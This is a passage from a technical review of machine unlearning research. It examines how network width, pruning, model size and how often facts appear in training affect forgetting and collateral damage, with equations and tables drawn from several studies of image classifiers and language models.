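Alon and Dar's explanation is that a wide network can represent more complicated functions, which lets it memorise an odd image and also lets an unlearning method undo the memorisation without changing the decision boundary elsewhere.

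A linear model makes the reasoning concrete. Suppose that a model has $d$ weights $w$ and predicts $w\cdot x$ for an input $x$. It has fitted $n$ retained inputs and one input $x_f$ that it should forget. An edit $\Delta$ leaves the retained predictions alone if $\Delta\cdot x_i = 0$ for every retained input. When $d$ is no larger than $n$, the retained inputs generally point in every available direction, so the only such edit is zero, and changing the prediction for $x_f$ must disturb something else. When $d$ is larger than $n$, part of $x_f$ points in a direction that no retained input uses. Call this part $u$. The edit

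$$\Delta = \frac{c\,u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

changes the prediction for $x_f$ by exactly $c$ and the retained predictions by nothing.

If the inputs are random, with coordinates of variance 1, then $\lVert u\rVert^2$ is about $d-n$, and the prediction for a new, unrelated input typically changes by $c/\sqrt{d-n}$. With 1,000 retained inputs, that is 0.1$c$ for a model with 1,100 weights and 0.016$c$ for one with 5,000. But if the new input has a correlation of 0.5 with $x_f$, its prediction changes by about 0.5$c$ in both models. Extra weights therefore reduce the change for unrelated inputs but not for inputs similar to the forgotten one, as in the overlap calculation for features. We can't tell from Alon and Dar's scores whether their networks behave the same way, because test error averages over all the images, and pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures show similar things.

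### When a model already fits everything

The extra directions in the linear model also cause a problem. The retained inputs have no component along $u$, so training on them never changes the weights in that direction, and whatever the model stored there to fit $x_f$ remains.

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) starts from the problem that a common definition of unlearning fails for overparameterized networks. For smaller models, researchers often define successful unlearning as reaching a model that minimizes the loss on the retain set, which works when only one model does so. An overparameterized network usually fits the retained data perfectly before unlearning begins, so by this definition the original network has already unlearned, even though it still contains what it learned from the data to be forgotten.

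The usual tools also lose their grip. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for one example is

$$2\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction and $y$ the correct answer. If the network fits the example exactly, the first factor is zero, and so is the whole gradient. This is true of the retained examples and of the ones to be forgotten, so neither ordinary training nor gradient ascent has anything to push with. Classifiers usually train with a different loss, whose gradient shrinks in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. The push is then very small but not zero. Gradient ascent starts slowly, gathers speed as $p$ falls, and can easily overshoot. That may be part of the reason why such methods need so much tuning on wide networks.

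Block and colleagues propose a definition that picks out one model among the many that fit the retained data, namely the simplest:

$$\min_{\theta}\; R(\theta)\quad\text{such that } \theta \text{ minimizes the loss on } D_r$$

The function $R$ measures complexity, for instance by the squared length of the weight vector. The idea is that a model is more complex than it needs to be if it keeps a memory that the retained data don't require.

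Their remedy uses the gradient of the prediction, $\nabla_\theta f(x)$, which doesn't vanish when the loss does. Starting from the original weights $\theta^*$, they look for the change $\Delta$ that minimizes $R(\theta^*+\Delta)$ while staying orthogonal to $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$ for every retained example. To a first approximation, such a change leaves the retained predictions unchanged. In the linear model, with squared length as $R$, this removes the part of the weights outside the span of the retained inputs, leaving exactly the smallest-norm weights that fit the retained data. In a deep network the method is only approximate, because the gradients change as the weights move. Enforcing the constraint for every example would also be infeasible with a language model's training set, so in practice one would have to use a sample.

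Gradient ascent can still work in this regime if the step size is right. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) analyses networks trained long enough to satisfy the KKT optimality conditions. The weights are then a weighted sum of terms, one for each training example, and forgetting an example amounts to subtracting its term. A single gradient-ascent step of a carefully chosen size nearly does this, and the paper describes a setting in which the step also preserves performance on new data. The proof covers small, idealized networks, but it fits what Alon and Dar saw with NegGrad after a thorough search over step sizes.

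So the two papers are compatible. Spare directions let an unlearning method change a wide network locally, but they also let a poorly targeted method leave the memory intact. Width helps only if the method acts on the directions that hold the memory.

A method that scores well may still produce a network quite unlike a retrained one. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied the low-loss paths that often connect separately trained networks. Their results suggest that most approximate unlearning methods produce networks that work differently inside from retrained ones, and that networks in the same low-loss region can differ a great deal on privacy measures. Alon and Dar's scores measure behaviour, so they don't show whether unlearned networks of any width work like retrained ones internally.

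### Whether pruned networks contradict the result

Jia and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of Alon and Dar. They pruned a ResNet-18 before unlearning, setting the smallest 95% of its weights to zero, and unlearning then worked better. They tested four unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each unlearned model was from a retrained one by averaging the gaps in four percentages: error on the forget set, success at hiding membership, accuracy on the retain set and accuracy on test images.

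| Method | One class, full network | One class, pruned | Random tenth, full network | Random tenth, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 25.78 | 11.50 | 2.74 | 1.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.12 | 6.41 | 4.26 | 3.05 |
| Fisher forgetting | 5.32 | 1.98 | 5.08 | 4.50 |
| Influence unlearning | 5.41 | 1.10 | 4.07 | 3.08 |

(Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights, and influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set.)

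The gap shrank in every case, mostly because of more thorough forgetting. After fine-tuning on the other nine classes, the full network still recognised 77% of the images in the class it should have lost, although its accuracy on the retained images was almost perfect. Block and colleagues' analysis predicts this sort of failure. The pruned network recognised 26% of the images in the class it should have lost.

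Jia and colleagues' results show that pruned networks forget more completely, but they are mixed on whether pruned networks forget more selectively. When the target was a whole class, gradient ascent left the full network with 92.6% accuracy on retained images and the pruned network with 87.7%. When the target was a random tenth of the images, the full network had 93.3% and the pruned one 95.4%. Fine-tuning did equally little damage to both networks. Even without unlearning, pruning lowered a retrained network's test accuracy by about 3 points.

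A pruned network also differs from a narrow one. Pruning individual weights leaves the number of channels unchanged, so a layer's activations have as many dimensions as before. The pruned ResNet-18 was still overparameterized by Alon and Dar's standard, because it fitted 99.99% of its training images after retraining. With 5% of its weights, it had about 560,000 parameters, slightly more than the roughly 450,000 a narrow ResNet-18 needs to begin fitting CIFAR-10. Both results could hold if unlearning works best in a network with enough capacity to fit the data but not much more. Jia and colleagues did see forgetting trade off against accuracy once they pruned 99% of the weights.

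They also offer a theoretical reason. For gradient ascent on a single example, they bound the distance between the weights after unlearning and the weights after retraining by an expression proportional to

$$\eta^2\, t\,\lVert m\odot(\theta_t-\theta_0)\rVert_2\;\sigma(m)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the number of training steps, $\theta_t-\theta_0$ is how far the weights moved during training, and $\sigma(m)$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The mask $m$ restricts the calculation to weights that survive pruning, so the bound falls as more weights are pruned. Taken at face value, this implies that size makes unlearning harder. But the bound is only an upper limit on the distance between weights, which is a poor guide to behaviour in networks where many different weight settings fit the data equally well.

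Sparsity alone may not be enough to improve unlearning. Another pruning method, which alternates pruning with further training on the full data, produced the most accurate sparse networks but no better unlearning. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on training data that included the forget set. Unlearning depends on which weights remain and what they learned, as well as how many there are.

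### How much carries over to language models

Alon and Dar's evidence on width is about small sets of images, and removing those is a different task from removing a subject such as biology. A classifier that forgets 200 memorised photographs, some of them of cats, still recognises cats because it was trained on thousands of other cat photographs, and it should keep that ability. The target is whatever the network stored about those particular images beyond the general pattern, whereas removing biology means removing the general pattern itself. Jia and colleagues' removal of a whole class is closer to removing a subject, but a classifier can stop naming a class by changing little more than its final layer.

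Most language models are also not overparameterized in the sense used here, since Marek and colleagues' estimates imply that developers usually train them on far more text than they can memorise. The loss on most of that text stays well above zero, so its gradients don't vanish. Alon and Dar moved their networks across the threshold by adding capacity while keeping the data fixed, whereas making a language model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text does not move it across.

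The closest match in language models is memorised text, such as a much-copied passage, or invented facts learned by fine-tuning on a small dataset, as in the TOFU benchmark. The model fits such a forget set almost perfectly, so the wide classifiers are a reasonable guide to what might happen. Unlearning could plausibly remove a memorised passage from a larger model with little damage elsewhere, provided the method is properly tuned for the model's size. Test error, membership inference and maps of decision regions cannot measure whether the passage would come back quickly with further training.

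## Unlearning in Qwen2.5 language models of increasing size

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, is where the image-classifier results are most likely to carry over to language models. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Federico Di Gennaro, Alexander Shevchenko and Fanny Yang used it to compare Qwen2.5 models, which are open-weight models from Alibaba, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Width grows with each size, from 896 to 3,584 dimensions, while depth varies unevenly between 24 and 36 layers. All four models learned and unlearned the same text.

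### The margin and the stopping rule

Most unlearning methods train for a fixed number of steps, after which researchers pick the best of several saved versions. Margin self-correction (MASC), the method that Di Gennaro and colleagues propose, has a built-in rule for when to stop. It compares each token of an unwanted answer with its likeliest rivals. Let $z_y$ be the score that the model gives to the original token, before it converts scores into probabilities, and let $z_1,\dots,z_k$ be the scores of the $k$ likeliest alternatives (ten of them on TOFU). The margin is

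$$m = z_y - \log\sum_{v=1}^{k} e^{z_v}$$

Applying the function $\sigma$ from SimNPO to the margin gives the probability of the original token when the only other choices are those ten rivals, so a margin of 0 means a probability of 50%. The forget loss lowers this probability to about 65% and then stops acting on that token. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original ones.

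Training ends when, in a small random sample of the forget set, no more than 47.5% of the tokens still have a probability above 70% relative to competing tokens. This can still make exact reproduction of an answer unlikely, because the model has to get every token right. If at least 11 tokens in a 20-token answer have a probability of 70% or less, the probability of the whole answer is at most $0.7^{11}$, or about 2%. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the exact wording, so the model might still give the same fact in other words.

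The rule also makes model sizes easier to compare, because it stops every model at roughly the same degree of forgetting. If a larger model memorised more, it trains for longer. SimNPO, the other method tested at all four sizes, has no such rule.

### What larger models memorised

Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all the invented authors. They then measured ROUGE, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one, on the original questions and paraphrases of them. They fitted each set of scores with a curve $s(N) = CN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters.

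The exponent was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for the paraphrases. According to these fits, a model ten times larger scores $10^{0.269} \approx 1.86$ times as high on the original questions, but only $10^{0.111} \approx 1.29$ times as high on the paraphrases. The fit for the original questions can't hold for much larger models, because ROUGE cannot exceed 1 and the 7-billion-parameter model already scores close to 1.

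Memory doesn't explain all of this growth. Before fine-tuning, when no model had seen the invented authors, the smallest model scored 0.198 on the original questions and the largest 0.425, presumably because larger models make more plausible guesses. If the largest model scored about 1 after fine-tuning, the fitted curve puts the smallest at about 0.49. Fine-tuning would then have added roughly 0.29 to the smallest model's score and 0.57 to the largest model's, so the larger model did memorise more.

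### What remained after unlearning

Next, Di Gennaro and colleagues used each method to unlearn a tenth of the data. The table shows the values of their fitted curves at the smallest and largest model sizes. Retain utility is TOFU's combined score for the abilities the model should keep.

| Method and measure | Exponent | 0.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASC, overlap on original questions | 0.018 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
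| MASC, overlap on paraphrases | −0.041 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| MASC, retain utility | 0.157 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SimNPO, overlap on original questions | −0.004 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SimNPO, overlap on paraphrases | 0.019 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO, retain utility | 0.149 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

For both methods, retain utility rises by about half as model size increases fourteenfold, while the forget scores fluctuate with no clear trend. The utility curves fit the data closely.

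Forget scores are flat across model sizes partly because they have reached a floor. In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on TOFU without the authors to be forgotten. These models still had an overlap of 0.37 to 0.41 on questions about those authors, and the Qwen2.5 models came down to about the same level at every size. That is a good result for the two methods, but scores at the floor can't show whether one model has forgotten more thoroughly than another.

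### Whether larger models lost less

Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that larger models preserve more retain utility. In their data, larger models end up with more, but this may be only because they started with more. TOFU's standard utility score includes questions about real authors and general facts, which larger models answer better before any fine-tuning. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe the score as covering retained data, but their figures for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters fit TOFU's broader definition. The three scores for retained authors have a harmonic mean of 0.71, while the reported utility is 0.63.

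To find out whether larger models lose less, one would need each model's utility before unlearning, and the paper doesn't give it by size. It is still possible to say what the answer depends on. If utility before unlearning followed a curve $C_0N^{\alpha_0}$, the fraction that a model keeps would be

$$\frac{C}{C_0}\,N^{\alpha-\alpha_0}$$

with $\alpha$ at about 0.15. Larger models keep a larger fraction only if $\alpha_0$ is below 0.15. If it equals 0.15, every model loses the same fraction and the larger ones lose more points.

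Yu and colleagues do report starting utilities for two small Llama 3.2 models, 0.599 at 1 billion parameters and 0.666 at 3 billion. These figures imply that starting utility grows as parameter count to the power of about 0.1. If Qwen2.5 behaved similarly, the fraction of starting utility kept by its largest model would be about 1.14 times the fraction kept by its smallest. The estimate rests on only two models from another family, but it suggests that any real advantage of larger models is much smaller than the rise in final utility.

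The next table compares their results for the two Llama models when forgetting 5% of the authors. The probability is what each model gives to the forgotten answers. Before unlearning, it was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.95 in the larger one. The last two columns give the share of its starting utility that each model lost.

| Method | Probability, 1 billion | Probability, 3 billion | Utility lost, 1 billion | Utility lost, 3 billion |
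|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.21 | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.17 | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| NPO | 0.36 | 0.22 | 20.7% | 16.2% |
| RMU | 0.36 | 0.60 | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Cascade | 0.16 | 0.23 | 10.0% | 14.3% |

(Cascade is Yu and colleagues' own method, which also weakens the internal activity that distinguishes unwanted text from retained text.)

The larger model ended with higher utility under all of these methods, but it didn't always lose less utility. Gradient difference gives the cleanest comparison because both models forgot equally, and the larger model clearly lost less utility. Under RMU, the larger model also lost less utility, but it forgot much less too. Under Cascade, it forgot slightly less and lost more utility. Overall, these results slightly favour the larger model.

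In the same experiments on two Qwen3 models, the smaller model had higher utility after unlearning, but its utility fell more. The model with 1.7 billion parameters started with a utility of 0.495 and the one with 4 billion started at 0.409. Cascade brought the probability of the forgotten answers to about 0.1 in both. Afterwards, the smaller model scored 0.436, a loss of 12%, and the larger scored 0.418, slightly above its starting level.

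Tang and Khanna tested a wider range of Llama models on TOFU. The overall score of plain SimNPO was 0.681 at 1 billion parameters, 0.688 at 3 billion and 0.752 at 8 billion. This score combines forgetting with final utility, so a model that has higher utility before unlearning also tends to score higher. Final utility was higher at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion for five of the six methods they compared. With gradient difference, it fell from 0.593 to 0.539, although this method showed the clearest advantage for larger models in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The three Llama models differ in more than size, since Meta made the two smaller ones by pruning and distilling larger models.

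Other comparisons within a model family add little evidence about how much forgetting harms a model's other abilities. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) removed memorised passages from GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Its method had the lowest memorisation scores at all three sizes and stayed competitive on other abilities, but the paper compares methods rather than model sizes. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, and found the larger version harder to unlearn. After NPO, the 13-billion-parameter model still gave the exact answer to 36% of the questions it should have forgotten, compared with 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model also kept more of its general abilities. A model that changes less under the same training would show both effects, so they are not evidence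 of a better trade-off between forgetting and keeping general abilities.

### Settings, seeds and recovery

Di Gennaro and colleagues list one set of MASC settings for TOFU and don't say whether they retuned either method at each size. The stopping rule makes this less of a problem for MASC than for SimNPO. However, MASC freezes the model's weights and trains only adapters, which are small matrices added to those weights. If the adapters had the same rank at every size, they made up a smaller share of the larger models, which could have limited the damage regardless of how those models store knowledge. With Llama 2, training all the weights instead of adapters gave similar results, but Di Gennaro and colleagues report that check at only one size.

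They averaged the scaling results over several random seeds but didn't say how many. Results can vary a lot between seeds. In their main TOFU experiment, which used a single 7-billion-parameter model, MASC's score for avoiding the original wording was 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Differences between the four model sizes would have to be larger than that to be visible in a few runs.

The paper's only recovery test rounds the weights to 4 bits, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs. Rounding can restore forgotten text if unlearning moved the weights by less than the rounding step. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, SimNPO cut the score for word-for-word memorisation from 99.7 to 0, but rounding raised it back to 71. With MASC, the score stayed below 1 after rounding. On the news part, rounding raised the score from 8 to 38 for SimNPO and from 1 to 6 for MASC.

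SimNPO had therefore mostly suppressed the Harry Potter text, and half of the evidence in the scaling study comes from SimNPO. The paper runs the rounding test only on 7-billion-parameter models, so it doesn't show whether more suppressed text remains in larger models. It might, because a larger network may need smaller changes to each weight to reach the same forget score, and rounding would then undo more of its unlearning. Tang and Khanna also ran their relearning test only at 3 billion parameters.

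### Forgetting by prompt

An earlier result shows that unlearning can appear to improve with size even when the model has lost nothing. In *In-Context Unlearning*, Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024) used examples in the prompt to make models "forget" training data without changing their weights. They first fine-tuned four sizes of the Bloom language model, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. To make a model "forget" ten of its training reviews, they wrote a prompt containing those reviews with wrong labels, then six other reviews with correct labels, and finally the review to classify.

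They then measured how well an attacker could recognise the forgotten reviews as training data. Compared with no unlearning, the attack got worse by 42% at 560 million parameters, 43% at 1.1 billion, 51% at 3 billion and 54% at 7.1 billion. Accuracy on new reviews after unlearning also rose, from 86.1% at 560 million parameters to 89% at 3 billion.

This is pure suppression, since anyone with the weights can leave out the prompt and the model goes back to its old behaviour. The trend probably reflects larger models' better ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning could train a similar pretence into the weights, which would fit the suppression that *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* found in larger models.

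### When the model family matters more than size

Two models of nearly the same size can respond very differently to the same unlearning procedure. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each and used gradient ascent, with the same default settings, to remove them from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity on these passages rose by a factor of 5.2 in the Llama model and 12.85 in the slightly smaller Qwen model. NPO and UNDIAL, a method that trains the model on an adjusted copy of its own predictions, raised perplexity on the same passages by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65.

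Su and colleagues also measured the damage elsewhere. In the Llama model, gradient ascent raised perplexity 3.8 times on other passages about the same subject and 2.42 times on passages about different subjects. To compare runs that forget by different amounts, they divide the logarithm of the increase on other text by the logarithm of the increase on the forgotten text:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{before, other text})}{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{before, forgotten text})}$$

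A value of 0 means perfectly selective removal, and 1 means that the model lost the targeted knowledge and other knowledge equally. The averages for Llama give about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for different subjects, so gradient ascent was barely selective even on different subjects. This measure would suit a comparison between model sizes, but Su and colleagues didn't vary size within a family.

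Yu and colleagues tested newer Qwen models on TOFU and found the opposite difference between families. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the answers to be forgotten to below 0.3 in the Llama models, but left it at 0.98 in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.89 in the 4-billion-parameter one. Extreme memorisation may explain the result for the smaller Qwen3 model, which began at 0.9985, because the gradient almost vanishes when the model is that certain. It doesn't explain the result for the larger one, which began at 0.964, close to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's 0.951. The gap between the families is far larger than the effect of size within either one.

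Size comparisons on WMDP, the benchmark that comes closest to testing the removal of a whole subject, have a serious problem because they mix model families. *The WMDP Benchmark* compared Zephyr-7B with Yi-34B. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) covers models from Phi-1.5B to Yi-34B, each from a different developer. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) also goes up to Yi-34B, and its settings differ widely between models. Its learning rate for NPO is ten times higher for Qwen2.5-14B than for Zephyr-7B, and its version of RMU pushes the activations of Qwen2.5-14B about ten times as far as those of Llama-3.1-8B. These choices may be sensible, but they mean that a difference in results could come from the settings, the architecture or the size.

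Careful tuning doesn't always solve the problem. *RepSelect* (2026) searched automatically for RMU settings on models from three families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. For some models, the search chose a learning rate so small that RMU hardly changed them. A trend line through such models would largely reflect how well RMU suits each architecture.

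## Unlearning common and rare facts in models of different size

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested forgetting in the Qwen2.5 models by asking them questions, and on that test the larger models forgot roughly as well as the smaller ones. But a model can fail a question about a person's employer and still name the employer when it completes a sentence about that person. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Aravind Krishnan, Siva Reddy and Marius Mosbach ran both kinds of test on models of four sizes. They also varied how often the models had seen each fact during training.

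### Training on biographies, unlearning questions

Krishnan and colleagues generated biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography gives a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, with one sentence per fact and wording drawn at random from 50 templates. They also wrote six questions about each person, with answers, and split the people into four groups:

- The retain group contained half of the people. The models trained on their biographies and on the questions about them.
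- The frequent group contained a sixth of the people. Their biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, in varying words.
- The rare group was the same size, and its biographies appeared at the normal rate.
- The utility group contained the remaining sixth. Unlearning never targeted these people, so they served to measure collateral damage.

Training included no questions about the last three groups. To answer one, a model had to apply a skill learned from the retain group to a fact that appeared only in a biography.

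The four models used the GPT-2 architecture, had 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, and were trained on the same data. All four completed the biographies almost perfectly. Their scores on unseen questions levelled off at around 80% for each group, so scores for frequent and rare facts were nearly equal before unlearning.

The models could store far more than these facts required. A birthday, drawn from 67,200 possible dates, takes about 16 bits to store, and each of the other facts takes roughly as much or less. The facts about all 10,000 people therefore take about a million bits. Even the smallest model could hold 40 million bits by the lower of Marek and colleagues' estimates, 2 bits per parameter. With this much spare capacity, the models resemble the wide image classifiers more than ordinary language models.

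Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one kind of fact at a time, such as employers, for either the frequent or the rare group. They used only question–answer pairs, not biographies, and the retain set consisted of questions about the retain group. They compared gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training, which trains the model to answer "I don't know".

### Frequent facts and larger models

In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent pushed the score on the targeted employer questions below 20% for both frequent and rare people. Frequent and rare facts were equally easy to remove by this measure, but the model's score for completing the employer sentence in the targeted biographies stayed about 20 points higher for frequent people than for rare ones.

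Unlearning also damaged the model's knowledge of the utility group. Its score fell by 25% on questions about these people, but by only 10% on completing their biographies. Much of the damage was apparently to its ability to answer questions.

Frequent facts were harder to remove at all four model sizes, with both gradient ascent and SimNPO. Larger models' scores on the targeted questions fell further relative to the starting level, but these models completed the targeted biographies better.

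Refusal training, by contrast, removed almost nothing, so the difference between frequent and rare facts disappeared. The models learned to say "I don't know", a phrase that had never appeared in their training data, but their scores on the targeted biographies never dropped below 98% for either group.

The unlearning settings confound the trend with size. Krishnan and colleagues searched for good settings and chose a learning rate 2.5 times lower for the two larger models than for the two smaller ones, along with a heavier weight on the retain loss. The lower learning rate could leave more of the biographies intact. It could also just compensate for width, because the same small change to every weight has a larger total effect in a wider layer. The cleanest comparisons are between the 20- and 50-million-parameter models and between the 124- and 210-million-parameter models, because the models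 in each pair have the same settings and depth but different widths. The paper discusses only the overall trend.

### Two readings of the same numbers

Whether this trend counts for or against larger models depends on how one classifies the biographies. The invented scores below follow the same pattern.

| Score | Smaller model, before → after | Larger model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the targeted people | 80 → 20 | 80 → 8 |
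| Completing the same people's biographies | 100 → 50 | 100 → 80 |

Completion of the biographies fell by 20 points in the larger model and 50 in the smaller one. The larger model therefore did worse if the biographies are part of what the model should forget. If they count as knowledge to keep, it did better, losing 0.28 points of completion per point of forgetting (20 for 72), compared with 0.83 (50 for 60) in the smaller model.

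The first reading is right for most purposes. Somebody who asks a company to delete their employer's name from a model wants the fact gone. A model that doesn't answer the question but fills in the employer when given the first half of the sentence still contains the fact, and anyone who can prompt it with plain text can extract it. The second reading makes sense when the target is a particular set of questions, such as a leaked exam whose answers are common knowledge.

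The fair measure of collateral damage in this experiment is the utility group, because nobody asked the model to forget those people.

### Why finer control can produce suppression

The forget loss in this experiment depends only on the answers to questions. Suppose a model's activity is a vector $q$ when it reads a question about a person's employer and $b$ when it reads the matching sentence in the biography, both of length 1. As in the linear model used earlier for the image classifiers, the smallest edit that lowers the correct answer's score on the question also lowers it on the biography, in proportion to the overlap $q\cdot b$. The score on the biography falls half as much as the score on the question at an overlap of 0.5 and a fifth as much at 0.2, but the forget loss is equally low in both cases.

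If larger networks represent different inputs more separately, this can help them forget biology while keeping chemistry, but it can also let them forget a fact in one form and keep it in another. That can happen here because facts appear in both questions and biographies, and the forget set covers only one of these forms. One remedy is to put many forms of each fact into the forget set, and larger models may need more of them.

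Firmer memorisation, rather than separation, could also explain these results. A model that has memorised a fact firmly gives the correct word a large lead over the next most likely word. If unlearning the questions reduces that lead by 5 points for the biographies, the model loses a fact with a lead of 4 and keeps a fact with a lead of 8. Ten times as many repetitions would plausibly produce a larger lead, which would explain why frequent facts survive better. Larger models may simply memorise everything more firmly. Measuring the overlap between $q$ and $b$ at each size would help to decide between the two explanations, but Krishnan and colleagues looked only at the outputs.

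Other tests also find knowledge that direct questions miss. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) described a real person without giving the name and asked the model to pick another fact about the same person from a list. It tested models before and after three kinds of unlearning, on cases where the original model scored 100%. After unlearning, Qwen3-8B still scored 58–69%, and it named the supposedly forgotten person in its written reasoning in about 90% of cases. Llama-3-8B fell to 35–40%, but its accuracy on people it should have remembered also fell, to 37–52%. The two models are the same size, so this comparison cannot show a trend with size.

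Even without unlearning, language models have more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones, although they store both at nearly the same rate, according to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). An unlearning method that only blocks recall would leave a popular fact stored but hard to recall, as rare facts often are.

### Real facts in OLMo-7B

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the frequency experiment on OLMo-7B, a language model whose training text is public. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other. They used three sets of questions, on capitals, book authors, and assorted facts from Wikipedia, and divided each set into rare, medium and common facts.

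| Questions | Median count, rare facts | Median count, common facts |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
| Assorted facts | 226 | 185,913 |

They unlearned either the rare or the common facts, using the facts of medium frequency as the retain set. They then tested whether the model could answer paraphrased questions and judge whether a given answer to a question was true or false.

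For the same loss of utility, the model retained the common facts better on the paraphrased questions. Where its score for common facts on those questions did fall, its true-or-false score stayed at 99% or more, so it had stopped stating the facts but could still recognise them. This is the same mismatch as in the small models, but one size isn't enough to confirm the trend.

The damage to other abilities also depended on the test. Answers to open questions got worse as unlearning went on, but scores on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, did not decline. The settings were also hard to get right, and Krishnan and colleagues found that the model collapsed more often than it forgot effectively.

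Their counts are a rough guide to how familiar a fact is. For example, they count the author of *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice* as a rare fact, with 128 occurrences, presumably because few texts use the play's full title. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks mentions of people and things instead of matching exact strings, also found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets during pretraining. But the gaps in the table are so wide that a few misclassified facts probably don't matter much to the overall comparison.

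### Popular and rare facts in Llama models

*The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper from the ACL computational linguistics conference, studies scale and the unlearning of real facts. It introduces UNLamb, a benchmark of 11,600 questions about real facts, ranked by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. In the main experiment, the forget set was either the most popular or the least popular tenth of the facts, and the retain set was the middle 80%. The paper also tests two sets of related facts, one that shares subjects with the forgotten facts and one that shares answers.

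They tested Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma with 7 billion. They fine-tuned each model on all the questions, then applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO or RMU. The score is again ROUGE.

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove from larger models, and that removing them often damages related knowledge. In the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, using gradient ascent to remove popular facts lowered the score on those facts from 1.00 to 0.19, but it also lowered the score on the retain set from 0.99 to 0.41 and on other facts about the same subjects from 1.00 to 0.32. Using it to remove rare facts lowered the score on them only from 0.97 to 0.63, and the retain set score fell to 0.87.

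The smaller models are a poor basis for comparison, however, because they hardly knew the facts. After fine-tuning, the scores on the retain set were 0.13 at 1 billion parameters, 0.34 at 3 billion and 0.99 at 8 billion. A model that starts at 0.13 can't lose much. Borisiuk and colleagues say such a test is only meaningful from 8 billion parameters up. Calculating the share of its starting score that each model lost after unlearning the popular facts partly corrects for this.

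| Method | Popular facts lost: 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion | Retain set lost: 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 78% | 89% | 81% | 40% | 74% | 59% |
| Gradient difference | 29% | 36% | 0% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| NPO | 72% | 34% | 59% | 30% | 63% | 16% |
| RMU | 22% | 35% | 12% | 22% | 28% | 40% |

I see no consistent effect of size here. With NPO, the largest model forgot more than the 3-billion-parameter model and lost much less of the retain set. With RMU, it forgot less and lost more of the retain set. Gradient difference had no effect on the largest model, which fits the claim that popular facts are harder to remove from it, but also means that the method did no damage. Facts about the same subjects were damaged most in the 3-billion-parameter model under three of the four methods.

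Scores on MMLU, a general exam, follow the opposite trend from the main result. After gradient ascent on the popular facts, MMLU fell by 4.9 points in the smallest model, 2.2 in the middle one and 1.1 in the largest. The smallest model lost the most points under every method.

The second family, Gemma, doesn't provide evidence about scale either. The Gemma model is almost the same size as the largest Llama model, yet gradient ascent barely lowered its score on popular facts, from 0.91 to 0.85. The same settings were too strong for the Llama model and too weak for Gemma. In the largest Llama model, with 15% of the facts as the target, doubling the learning rate of gradient ascent lowered the score on rare facts from 0.94 to 0.02 and also wiped out performance on the retain set. When results change this abruptly with the settings, three sizes from one family, run with a single random seed,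 can't support a general claim about scale. Two of those sizes had barely learned the material, so the claim rests on one model.

### Whether popular facts are harder to remove

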